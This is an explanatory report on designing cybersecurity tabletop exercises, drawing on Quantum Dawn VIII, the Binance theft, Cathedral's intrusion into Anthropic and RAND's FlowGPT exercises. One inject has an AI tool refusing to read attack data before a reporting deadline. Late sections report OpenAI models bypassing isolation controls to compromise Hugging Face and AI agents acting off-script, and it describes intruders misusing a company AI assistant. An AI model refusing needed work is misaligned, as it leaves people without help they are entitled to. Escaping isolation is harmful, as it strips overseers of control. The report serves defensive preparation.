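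| 11.15 | Wednesday, noon: the password change has locked out the engineers repairing the checkout | Reverse it, or find another way in? | CISO | Asks how each option affects all five incidents before choosing |
| 11.35 | Wednesday, 3 p.m.: the AI tool compiling the timeline refuses to read the attack data, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting Monday's theft to the privacy regulator is 11 hours away | What can the company report with incomplete facts? | Lawyer | Outlines a first report and a single list of all reporting deadlines |
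| 11.55 | Thursday, 8 a.m.: the night lead closed the sales system again overnight, and it was a false alarm | What happens to the night lead's authority? | Chief operating officer | Follows the written review rule and leaves the authority in place meanwhile |
| 12.15 | None: hotwash | What needs fixing first? | CISO | By 1 p.m., every fix has an owner and a date |

Someone will probably propose bringing in contractors on Wednesday. The facilitator should ask for the contract, the phone number and the hour the first contractor could start work. The same attackers may be targeting the contractor's other clients too, which could delay its help.

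The times in the last column measure how long people take to decide, not how long the work would take, which is especially uncertain for the mass password change. The Australian guidance recommends testing mass password changes and the ability to block network traffic quickly. The SANS Institute suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, including those that only software uses, and when staff last actually did it.

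The retailer will probably fail several rows the first time. Once the owners say they have made the fixes, it can repeat each failed row in 20 minutes without bringing the whole group back for another morning.

### One hour without a security team

A letting agency with 15 employees and an outside IT provider, for example, should follow Anthropic's simpler advice for small organisations before it rehearses anything: turn on automatic updates, let established providers run services such as email, and log in with passkeys or hardware keys, which resist phishing. These steps will probably protect it better than any exercise.

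The agency can then spend an hour rehearsing two simultaneous incidents, enough to overload a firm where one person handles everything. The owner, the office manager and someone who deals with clients take part, and the IT provider joins by phone after 30 minutes.

| Minutes | Inject | Decision | Owner | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Friday, 4.30 p.m.: a client says the agency's website asked for her card details, which it never does | Take the website down? | Agency's owner | Knows who can take it down and has their out-of-hours number on paper |
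| 15–30 | Nobody can open the files on the shared drive | Which problem comes first, and which computers should staff disconnect? | Office manager | Names one person for each problem and says how staff will reach clients without the files |
| 30–45 | The provider says that other customers have the same problem and it can't start until Monday | Wait, or call someone else? | Agency's owner | Gets a response time in hours and finds out whether the contract guarantees it |
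| 45–60 | None | What should the agency fix first? | Office manager | Lists no more than three fixes, each with a name and a date |

The small-business edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) suggests good questions for the provider. If hackers broke into the website, how quickly would the provider notice and tell the agency? Could it remove them and restore the site from a recent, secure backup? The provider should give a specific time for noticing and reporting the break-in and, if it says it can restore the site, the date of its last successful restoration.

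A firm that doesn't want to write its own scenario can use the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Exercise in a Box*. It includes discussions lasting 30 to 120 minutes and smaller exercises lasting 15 to 30, with instructions and a report form. Britain's NCSC has a free tool of the same name. The NCSC also publishes *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation*, a nine-step guide for small and medium-sized organisations that want to design their own exercises. The guide is for IT, risk and continuity staff, so the letting agency would do better to start with a ready-made exercise.

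### Quantum Dawn VIII

Five months before Anthropic published its advice, the finance industry ran a far larger exercise of overlapping crises, the eighth in a series called Quantum Dawn. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a US trade association, has run the series since 2011. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026) describes the earlier exercises, which rehearsed scenarios including a ransomware attack in 2021 and an outage at a cloud-based supplier in 2023.

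Some 1,000 people took part from 4 to 6 November 2025, according to the after-action report (SIFMA, 2026). They came from more than 100 financial institutions, and from public agencies, the organisations that process trades, and other industries. The exercise combined a tabletop with polls, expert panels and discussions inside each firm.

In the scenario, a Category 5 hurricane strikes near New Jersey and Long Island, floods data centres and keeps essential staff out of their offices. A break in a transatlantic cable disrupts communications between the United States and Europe. Ransomware then exploits a zero-day vulnerability at ACME Clearing, a fictional clearing house (a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and completes their trades). ACME disconnects itself, and the organisation at the centre of US settlement cuts it off too. Finally, a state actor claims responsibility for the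 cable break and the ransomware, and new malware appears.

AI was a theme for discussion in SIFMA's exercise and the subject of one of four panels, which covered its use by attackers and defenders, but SIFMA did not build the scenario around it. The exercise took place before Mythos Preview, so its designers had less reason to make the speed of AI-enabled attacks the main difficulty.

Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. But only 35% reported having credentials that help essential staff reach their workplaces during an emergency, and the existing credential scheme was closing. Andrew Retrum of Protiviti, which helped run the exercise, says in SIFMA's podcast about the results, *Inside Quantum Dawn VIII*, that two-thirds had never tested a cable cut or weren't sure whether they had. If the same people answered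 both questions, roughly a third or more were highly confident in their organisation but didn't know of any test of a cable cut, one of the four crises.

The after-action report advises firms to map the suppliers they depend on, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to spread staff and data centres over a wider area. It also advises them to practise disconnecting from a compromised supplier and reconnecting safely. SIFMA and a partner organisation published updated guidance on reconnection the following month.

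Kenneth Bentsen, SIFMA's president, said in the press release (SIFMA, 2026) that the exercise "demonstrated the sector's confidence in its ability to respond to disruption". The polls did measure confidence, but the published results don't report how long firms took to make decisions, so they can't show whether that confidence was justified.

The overlapping crises created what SIFMA calls "resource collisions", with several problems competing for the same people, fuel and generators. But Retrum says the organisers let each firm choose which crisis to concentrate on and play down the others. This was a sensible way to interest more than 100 very different firms, and participants liked it. It also let firms avoid the hardest part of Anthropic's exercise, which is leaving a serious incident unattended and taking responsibility for the result. The hurricane and the cable would mostly have kept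 building managers and network engineers busy, so a firm's security responders might never have faced a day like the retailer's Wednesday.

Quantum Dawn covered how one firm's containment can cause an outage at another, which a single company's exercise can easily miss. When ACME disconnects to protect others, its customers can no longer complete trades through it. The retailer would have the same problem if the delivery company cut the connection first. A bank could add a similar inject to a five-incident exercise by having a major supplier disconnect on Wednesday morning and asking who has the authority to reconnect, and on what evidence.

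A year later, AI was still "oddly peripheral to the action" at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries spent seven days defending simulated versions of their own countries' systems. The Irish teams faced data theft, attacks on the energy grid and interference with satellite communications, and one team lost control of its virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes. Organisers could make such a scenario reflect AI-enabled attacks without changing the story, by sending each inject before participants have finished dealing with the previous one.

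## Building an exercise from real incidents

A participant who dislikes a decision in an invented scenario, such as Quantum Dawn's hurricane or the retailer's Wednesday, can object that the situation would never arise. That objection is harder to make about an attack that happened last month. Accounts of real incidents also contain details that few scenario writers would think of, such as an executive learning of a $6 billion theft from social media just before bed. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems, both of which became public in October 2026, are good material for an exercise.

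### From a public account to an exercise

Building the exercise starts with a timeline, which should show when each event happened and when someone at the victim organization found out about it. News reports often leave out when the victim found out.

The next step is to mark each point where a different decision could have changed the outcome. A point counts only if someone could have made that decision with the information available at the time, which excludes much of what commentators say after an attack.

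The designer then replaces the victim's systems with the organisation's own, matching them by function. The retailer holds no cryptocurrency, but its refund system also sends money out without a person approving each payment. If a step in the real attack has no counterpart, dropping it is better than forcing a match.

The injects come last, and each should reveal only what staff would have known at that moment. "North Korean hackers control an engineer's computer" is a poor inject because it answers the questions the group should be asking. A better inject is that a new program has appeared on a live server under the engineer's name, at an hour when he doesn't usually work. The facilitator keeps the full story on a separate sheet and reveals each piece when somebody asks a question that would have uncovered it. If the answer would have taken two hours to find, the facilitator moves the scenario's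 clock forward two hours.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the attack to TraderTraitor, the group behind a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The North Korean leader's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover users' losses.

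The preparation began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (the accounts that hold its digital assets) installed a tampered version of a common developer program while looking for an AI coding tool. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names.

In September a supposed project director contacted a different engineer through a real job site. The engineer had one video interview with a fake recruiter and another with the "chief executive" of a company that didn't exist. He then downloaded a coding test onto his work computer, and malware hidden in the test gave the attackers access.

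On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the man they had targeted in June. It held a credential for putting new programs on live systems, and nine days later the attackers used that credential to reach the service that authorises transfers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The other steps were a poisoned program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model".

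The day after the Binance theft, experts who spoke to The National for *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. But that was very early, and attackers may use a model even for steps that don't require one. *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (Mynavi News, 2026) points out that Binance's initial report also didn't specify which function of the AI tool the attackers had abused. If they only used the tool's access to other computers, an ordinary administration program with the same access would have worked just as well. Either way, a company that gives an AI tool broad access should rehearse losing control of it.

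### Five decisions for the retailer

The table applies the method to the retailer, whose refund system takes the place of Binance's wallets.

| When | What happened at Binance | Decision to rehearse | What the retailer's staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Security replaced an engineer's computer after he installed a tampered program | Close the case, or also protect the colleagues whose names the attackers learned? | "The engineer who maintains the refund system has a clean laptop. Can we close the ticket?" |
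| September | A second engineer ran an interviewer's code on a work computer | Will the company punish someone who reports this? | A developer asks the head of HR, in confidence, whether applying for other jobs is a disciplinary matter |
| 20 October | The attackers used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers' computers | Who can switch the tool off? | Two engineers find changes on their computers that they didn't request, all made by the AI assistant |
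| 29 October, before the theft | A stolen credential allowed the attackers to put a program on a live system | Should one person's credential be enough? | A new program is running on the refund server under the name of an engineer who is at the cinema |
| 29 October, during the theft | Money left the wallets | Which switch actually stops the payments? | £40,000 in refunds has gone out in four minutes, and a customer is asking about it on social media |

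It would be unfair to judge the June decision by what happened in October, because replacing the computer and changing the credentials is a normal response. Binance says it detected and blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar tricks, and no team could follow up each one for months. But the retailer could add a question to its case-closing form about what the intruder learned. If the answer includes colleagues' names, the security team can warn those people and watch their accounts more closely for a few weeks, which takes little enough effort to justify without hindsight.

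The head of HR needs to be in the room for the September row. Segal notes that an employee who suspects a sham interview has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. He doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. In the exercise, the facilitator can ask the head of HR whether the retailer has made that promise, and where an employee would have read it.

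Segal also advises people to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. To his credit, he recommends this rather than his own company's product, which detects suspicious activity on video calls.

Binance said its security software had missed "0-day malware". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann replied that no such thing exists, because "zero-day" describes flaws, not malicious programs, and that two employees had been persuaded to run malware the software didn't recognise. If a scenario says the attackers used a zero-day, the group may conclude that nobody could have done anything. A scenario writer can instead say that the security software shows nothing unusual, so the group has to decide how far to trust it.

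### Authority without a working switch

The night of the theft is the most useful part for the retailer because Binance already had an arrangement the retailer lacked. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* reports that Binance's security and wallet teams may act on a hack without executive approval. The teams were already at work when Yi He, the co-chief executive, saw posts about the theft on X and logged back on at about 12:30 a.m. in Abu Dhabi.

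The Straits Times gives its times in New York and Abu Dhabi and Mynavi News in UTC. On a single clock, the sequence looks like this:

- 20.05 to 20.09 UTC: about 233 million units of one currency, XRP, leave five wallets.
- About 20.30: Yi sees the posts.
- 20.38: Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security non-profit SEAL, contacts Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. Tether starts freezing funds less than half an hour later.
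- 21.15: Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue".
- 21.18 and 21.25: Circle, another issuer, and then Tether announce that they have frozen more than $2.3 billion between them.
- 00.10: Binance cancels the permission that the attackers were using to empty one of its wallets.

That last step came about four hours after the first transfers, even though nobody had to wake an executive. Suspending withdrawals had not been enough, because the attackers had recorded their permission on the blockchain, outside Binance's withdrawal system. Binance divides control of its wallet keys among several parties so that no one person can steal the money. This also meant that no one could cancel the permission alone, so staff had to carry out a special procedure. Meanwhile, funds from elsewhere in the exchange kept refilling the accounts that the attackers were emptying.

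A pre-authorised action is therefore only as effective as the control used to carry it out. The retailer's night lead might be allowed to stop refunds and press the right button within a minute, but refunds already in the bank's queue could still go out. The facilitator should ask which button stops the queue, who at the bank can cancel it at night, and whether the refund account is topped up automatically. If nobody knows, the group needs to run a live test with a few £1 refunds.

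The head of communications also has to decide what to say publicly and when. Binance made its first public statement after 70 minutes, and two partners had published figures within another ten minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October suggested that the incident might involve one engineer's laptop. Four days later the company described a campaign that had lasted months. The update's wording was suitably cautious, and the retailer's draft should be too. The inject might be that the bank will announce its own findings in ten minutes, whether or not the retailer is ready.

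### Switching off the company's own AI tool

Suppose the retailer's AI assistant answers staff questions about company systems, resets passwords and deploys approved code. On a Tuesday at 4 p.m., two engineers report changes that neither requested, and the records list the assistant as the source.

The group's first job is to find out who can disable the assistant. If the head of engineering bought it, the security team may have no control over it. Whoever disables it also has to cancel its credentials, because shutting off the chat interface may leave the assistant's own account active, and an intruder could keep using it. A reasonable target is for a named person to do both within ten minutes, at any hour.

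Then the facilitator asks what has stopped working. Participants write down everything they think the assistant does, and an engineer compares their lists with the record of systems it has logged into. Everyone will list the password resets, but they will usually miss something else, perhaps a nightly job that an employee set up in the spring and that now sends the warehouse its orders. The group has to decide which of these jobs can wait and who will do the rest by hand that evening.

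In the next inject, on Wednesday morning, the head of engineering asks for the assistant back. Before anyone agrees, somebody has to check what it did while the intruder could use it. They should use records from the systems the assistant changed or from a log it can't alter. The assistant's own account isn't a substitute, because the assistant may be wrong or still under the intruder's influence.

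The amount of work depends on how far back the check goes. Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions a day, one in 20 of which changes something, and an engineer needs ten minutes to find out who requested each change and why. A check covering nine days, the interval between the AI tool's misuse at Binance and the theft, would include 90 changes and take 15 hours. But an intruder may have had access to the assistant since taking over the first computer. If that happened six weeks before the check, the engineer would have 420 changes to review, which would take 70 hours. The group should choose the starting date before anyone opens the records, because otherwise it will tend to choose one that makes the work manageable.

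The retailer would have to reverse any changes that nobody requested. The assistant's other actions matter too, because an intruder may have used it to read passwords or plans without changing anything. The retailer would also have to replace every credential the assistant could see. Binance rebuilt its AI tool and the controls on access to it, so the head of engineering should expect recovery to take longer than a restart.

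### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, sells AI security tools to companies and federal agencies. In early October, Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's researchers had reached Anthropic's internal data and messages, according to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post. The researchers had worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws.

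Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and staff messages about advanced models. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

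Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which contained contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said they did not reach its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with its models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, the researchers had spent several days failing to break into its own software before they turned to its suppliers' software. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

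Both companies had reasons to present the incident as they did, since a dramatic break-in is good advertising for Cathedral and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But they agree that the break-in went through suppliers and reached real internal data, which are the facts an exercise needs. Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Washington Post's request. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but acknowledged that this is hard for everyone.

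The 12-hour figure covers the agents' search for a route but not the days of failed attempts before it. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* notes that the published details are too thin to show how much the agents did without human help. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access "the same day", which could mean an hour after the first alert or most of a day. For an exercise, 12 hours is a reasonable round number for how long an intruder with AI agents might need, but the facilitator should record it as an assumption.

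### A supplier breach on a 12-hour clock

In the retailer's version, the intruder starts at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday by exploiting a flaw in the company's recruitment and payroll software, which an outside supplier runs. Staff don't know the clock has started. The facilitator skips the quiet hours but adds any wait the group's decisions would cause. If the night lead asks the supplier first, and the supplier's helpline opens at 9 a.m., the facilitator moves the clock straight to hour 12.

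| Hour | What staff learn | Decision | A good answer includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (9 p.m.) | Nothing | None | |
| 4 (1 a.m.) | The payroll software's account is reading far more records than usual | Cut its connection to the retailer's systems? | The night lead's written authority, and where the switch is |
| 5 (2 a.m.) | The supplier's night number plays a recorded message | Wait for the supplier, or act alone? | A named contact at the supplier, or a decision that doesn't need one |
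| 7 (4 a.m.) | A sales tool from a second supplier is reading staff messages | Disconnect one supplier, or all of them? | A list of every outside product that can read staff messages |
| 9 (6 a.m.) | Wages are due today | Reconnect payroll for an hour? | Another way to pay people, such as asking the bank to repeat last month's payments |
| 12 (9 a.m.) | A stranger emails three employees' salaries, claims to be a researcher and promises that nobody took anything else | Whom should the company tell, and what should it believe? | The retailer's own records of what left its systems |

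Hour 7 is likely to cause the most trouble. Few companies have a complete list of the products connected to their messages, partly because employees can often connect a new one in a few clicks. A team without the list must choose between disconnecting only the product it has caught and disconnecting everything, including tools the night shift is using to respond.

The stranger's email is based on the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic. The retailer can't tell whether the sender is an honest researcher, a thief preparing a ransom demand or someone who has bought the data. Even an honest sender may not know everything that automated agents copied, so the lawyer needs the company's own logs before deciding what to report. If the supplier holds those logs, the group should find out whether the contract entitles the retailer to see them, and how soon.

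After hour 12 the supplier announces that it has fixed the flaw. Anthropic kept the affected products switched off until their makers confirmed the repairs. The retailer could do the same and also replace the passwords and access keys, since the intruder may have copied them. The chief operating officer should say how many days the business can manage without each product.

### A voice on the phone

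Either scenario can include a call from a fake executive. At 2.20 a.m., ten minutes after taking the sales system offline, the night lead gets a phone call. The caller sounds exactly like the chief operating officer, knows the night lead's name and mentions the engineer whose laptop the security team replaced in June. He says he has spoken to the CISO, the alarm was false, and the sales system must be back on within five minutes.

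None of these details proves who is calling. The attackers at Binance learned colleagues' names from a single computer, and an attacker can make a cloned voice say anything. The right response is to hang up and dial the chief operating officer's number from the printed list, not the number on the screen. If nobody answers, the system stays off and the night lead rings the first deputy. Five minutes of checking costs about £1,040 in lost sales, which is worth it to protect the customer database.

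The facilitator doesn't need voice-cloning software, because the real chief operating officer can read the script over the phone from another room. The inject is worth running twice, once with a fake call and once with a genuine one, without telling the night lead which is which. People who meet only fake calls may learn to refuse every order, including a real executive's order to reopen the shop. The genuine call also tests whether the executive can accept a junior employee hanging up on him.

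An order to shut something down should get the same check, but the night lead doesn't always have to wait for the result. If the conditions in the written rule apply, the night lead can go ahead with the shutdown on their own authority, whoever is calling. Otherwise, they shouldn't close the shop just because an unverified caller told them to.

Calling back works when an attacker imitates someone real. In August 2025, Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* relayed a developer's account of a friend who had lost $2 million after a call from someone posing as a known company founder. A message to the founder through the company's published address might have exposed the fraud. The friend's security software also blocked the caller's file the first time he tried to open it. The inject could therefore usefully include a caller who explains why the on-screen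 warning doesn't matter.

Independent checks help less when the person is invented. The Binance engineer's interviewer shared social media accounts full of personal photos and videos, and anyone who called the fictitious company would presumably have reached the attackers. In such cases, following Segal's advice about where to run the code protects better than trying to judge the person.

### When the AI service disappears

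A company can also lose access to an AI tool that nobody has compromised. This inject is based on the block on access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The retailer uses a hosted model to do the first check of security alerts, and at 10 a.m. on a Monday every request to the model starts to fail. The provider's website confirms that access has stopped but gives no date for its return. The facilitator shouldn't explain the cause, because a customer's staff may not learn it that morning and can't do anything about it.

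Suppose the model checks 300 alerts a day, closes 270 and passes 30 to the security team. At ten minutes each, those 30 take five hours. Without the model, all 300 would take 50 hours. The retailer's three engineers, working eight hours each on nothing else, would get through 144 alerts and leave 156 unread on the first day. They have to decide which kinds of alert to ignore, and the CISO should put that decision in writing so that nobody later treats an unread alert as one engineer's oversight.

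Somebody will suggest switching to another provider. The facilitator can ask whether the retailer already has an account there, whether its contract allows customer data to go to that company, and who has tried the other model on last month's alerts. Other customers will be switching that same morning, so the new service may be slow. The retailer could avoid depending on a provider by running an open model on its own computers, as Hugging Face's staff did in July, but it would need suitable hardware and someone who has set the model up beforehand.

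A harder version combines the loss with the assistant's compromise on Tuesday. The same jobs stop whether the company or the provider disables a tool, so the retailer needs to list them only once. The list should include work that employees do with AI on their own initiative. For example, an engineer who has relied for a year on a model to write recovery scripts may struggle without it on Monday, even if that work isn't on the official list.

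### The trouble with famous attacks

A famous attack is a poor basis for a whole programme of exercises. Attacks usually become famous because they are very large or very strange, and most are neither. After a theft of $6.34 billion, any board is likely to ask whether the same thing could happen to its own company, which is a fair question. But most incidents at large organisations still begin in the few ordinary ways that the NCSC counted, such as phishing and attacks on public-facing applications. A retailer that spent the year rehearsing for sham job interviews could neglect its online checkout, which is always exposed to the internet.

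The weight a famous case deserves depends on who the attackers were after. North Korean groups have used fake job offers for years, mainly against cryptocurrency and defence companies. In 2025 researchers at the security company ESET found that one wave had targeted three defence firms in Europe, some of them involved in drones. A small cryptocurrency exchange should therefore rehearse the Binance case closely. The retailer can borrow the AI tool and the refund switch from it, and treat the interview as one of several ways an intruder might get in.

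A well-known incident also makes a poor test, because participants who have read about Binance will suspect the AI assistant as soon as anyone mentions it. The group may appear to respond quickly when it is only remembering the news. The designer can keep the decision participants face and change the story around it. The intruder could enter through a supplier, or the money could leave in small refunds over three weeks rather than in four minutes. In one session out of several, the assistant's strange changes could turn out to be an engineer's honest mistake.

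The account of the incident may also change. Binance is still investigating, and its findings have not yet been independently reviewed. Its co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, has already described a longer campaign against hundreds of employees and systems. An exercise written in November might therefore depend on a step that investigators later correct, so the facilitator's sheet should give the date of the account it follows.

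The retailer can also draw on its own records. It could run one exercise a year based on a public case and another based on a near miss, such as a phishing email that four employees opened before a fifth reported it. Nobody outside the company has published an analysis of that email, so participants won't have read how it ended. The security team can also look up how long each step took, including how many hours passed before anyone read the report.

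## Exercises in which an AI model causes a national crisis

So far the retailer has rehearsed attacks on itself and its suppliers. If many criminals had the same capable AI model, they could launch such attacks on thousands of companies in one week, and the retailer's response would depend partly on what the model's developer and the government did. Senior officials practised handling a crisis of this kind in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, ran the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

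### FlowGPT

The exercises used RAND's "Day After" method, in which participants face a crisis that is already under way and must say what the government should do. Participants in a related American RAND series play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. At each European session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet, so people who usually draft options for a minister had to choose one.

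The scenario has two turns. In the first, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure of oversight and harming a business the country wanted to succeed.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. The government can pressure a developer it funds, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. The table shows how this difference affects four measures a government might consider.

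| Measure | Against FlowGPT | Against the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Close the criminals' accounts | Possible once the developer identifies them | There are no accounts to close |
| Obtain records of what the attackers asked for | The developer may have them | Any records are on the attackers' own computers |
| Strengthen the model's safeguards | The developer can do this for all users at once | Attackers can keep the old copy |
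| Fix exposed systems at hospitals and utilities | Helps | Helps just as much |

The first three measures only delay the threat, perhaps by the four to seven months that AISI estimated open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks. A Cabinet that spent the first turn negotiating with FlowGPT's developer without securing exposed systems would be little better prepared for the second.

### When attacks become a crisis

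The officials had trouble deciding when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. They had no agreed trigger for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Declaring a crisis too early may alarm the public over attacks that soon fade, but waiting too long leaves each ministry to respond by itself.

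British figures illustrate how a trigger might work. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, about three every two weeks. If such incidents occur at random and independently, a trigger set at five incidents in one week would go off about once a year when nothing unusual was happening, and one set at seven would do so about once every 18 years. If the true rate rose fivefold, the trigger set at seven would have about a two-in-three chance of going off in the first week.

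Seven therefore looks like the better choice, but real incidents cluster, and it can take days to work out how serious each one is. If the count takes ten days to compile, it will be of little use in a week-long crisis.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states need to know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before events cross a threshold. They rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises, then ranked them under several decision rules, such as favouring capabilities that help in most futures. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A government could start on both before its ministers agree on what counts as a crisis.

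That ranking is tentative, since the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. But a government doesn't need a precise ranking to set two triggers, a low one for steps that take little effort, such as a joint meeting of ministries, and a high one for emergency powers.

### Relying on the developer

The officials in the RAND exercises could not reliably judge for themselves how dangerous FlowGPT was. They depended on the developer's voluntary risk assessments and whatever else it chose to share. A company in that position has a reason to play down the danger, and even an honest company may not know in the first days how many of its users are criminals.

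Participants wanted governments to be able to evaluate AI risks independently, and they saw public funding and procurement as ways to obtain more information from developers. For instance, a grant agreement could require the developer to hand over evidence of serious misuse within 24 hours. That clause would be much easier to negotiate before the developer received the money.

Governments can't easily recruit the necessary experts once a crisis has begun. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a national security crisis and that hiring typically takes months. AISI, one of the organisers, is the kind of body the participants wanted, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But its tests of the Astra models also support the conclusion, because they gave the British government results that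 didn't come from OpenAI.

The officials couldn't decide what to protect first because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. A government can begin such an assessment without waiting for any AI company.

### Public advice and slow talks

Participants thought specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. If the government names the remote-access product that attackers are exploiting and explains how to disable it, a hospital's night staff can act, whereas they can do very little with advice to "stay vigilant". Attackers may also read the targeted advice and switch to another product, but a vague warning would do little to stop them either.

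The officials also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would protect more systems from criminals who attack everybody, but it could also reveal how a government had obtained the intelligence.

International negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and participants wanted arrangements that countries could activate quickly. The American think tank FDD (2026) describes similar problems at a NATO exercise, where some teams were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. The teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and ministries didn't always coordinate their public messages.

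### Why the exercises can't choose a policy

If 15 senior officials in an exercise can't say who declares a crisis, the gap exists in their real government too, and somebody can check the next morning whether another department has the answer. A claim that restricting access to FlowGPT would have reduced the attacks is harder to check, because it depends on how criminals would have reacted, which the organisers decide in an exercise.

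The problem remains when software plays the attacker. In July, US lawmakers took part in a war game about a crisis over Taiwan, in which an AI agent simulated cyberattacks on American ports, railways and utilities. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the agent had trained on academic research and public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy. The agent may have been less predictable than a script, but different documents might have produced a different opponent.

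The RAND scenario also shaped what the officials discussed. They worried about turning against a national champion because the organisers had included one in the scenario. The exercise had only 45 to 60 participants across the three sessions, and no comparison group faced the same events under a different policy.

More sessions would show which reactions recur. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, all based on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. But even if all ten groups had chosen the same policy, it might still fail in a real pandemic.

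Preparing for one detailed scenario can leave a country unprepared for a crisis that unfolds differently. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The safest lessons to take from FlowGPT are those that depend least on its plot, such as deciding who can declare a crisis and identifying which systems are exposed.

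### CISA's 2024 exercise and its playbook

Two years earlier, in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour exercise on AI security incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes it as the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. CISA led it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the participants looked for useful information to share and for weaknesses in their response plans. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.

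CISA held the second exercise that September and published the playbook in January 2025. The playbook is a voluntary guide to what companies should tell CISA about an incident or flaw involving an AI system, and what CISA will do with the information. It was still used as a reference in May 2026, when *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) presented a working definition that NIST shares with the playbook. That definition covers incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target.

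In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by an AI system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. The agencies want developers to run drills, score the severity of incidents and notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised. They also want developers to give the victims' responders a timeline and transcripts.

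The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why transcripts matter. OpenAI said its models had bypassed isolation controls during internal tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from their own records, and a transcript from OpenAI could have saved them some of that work.

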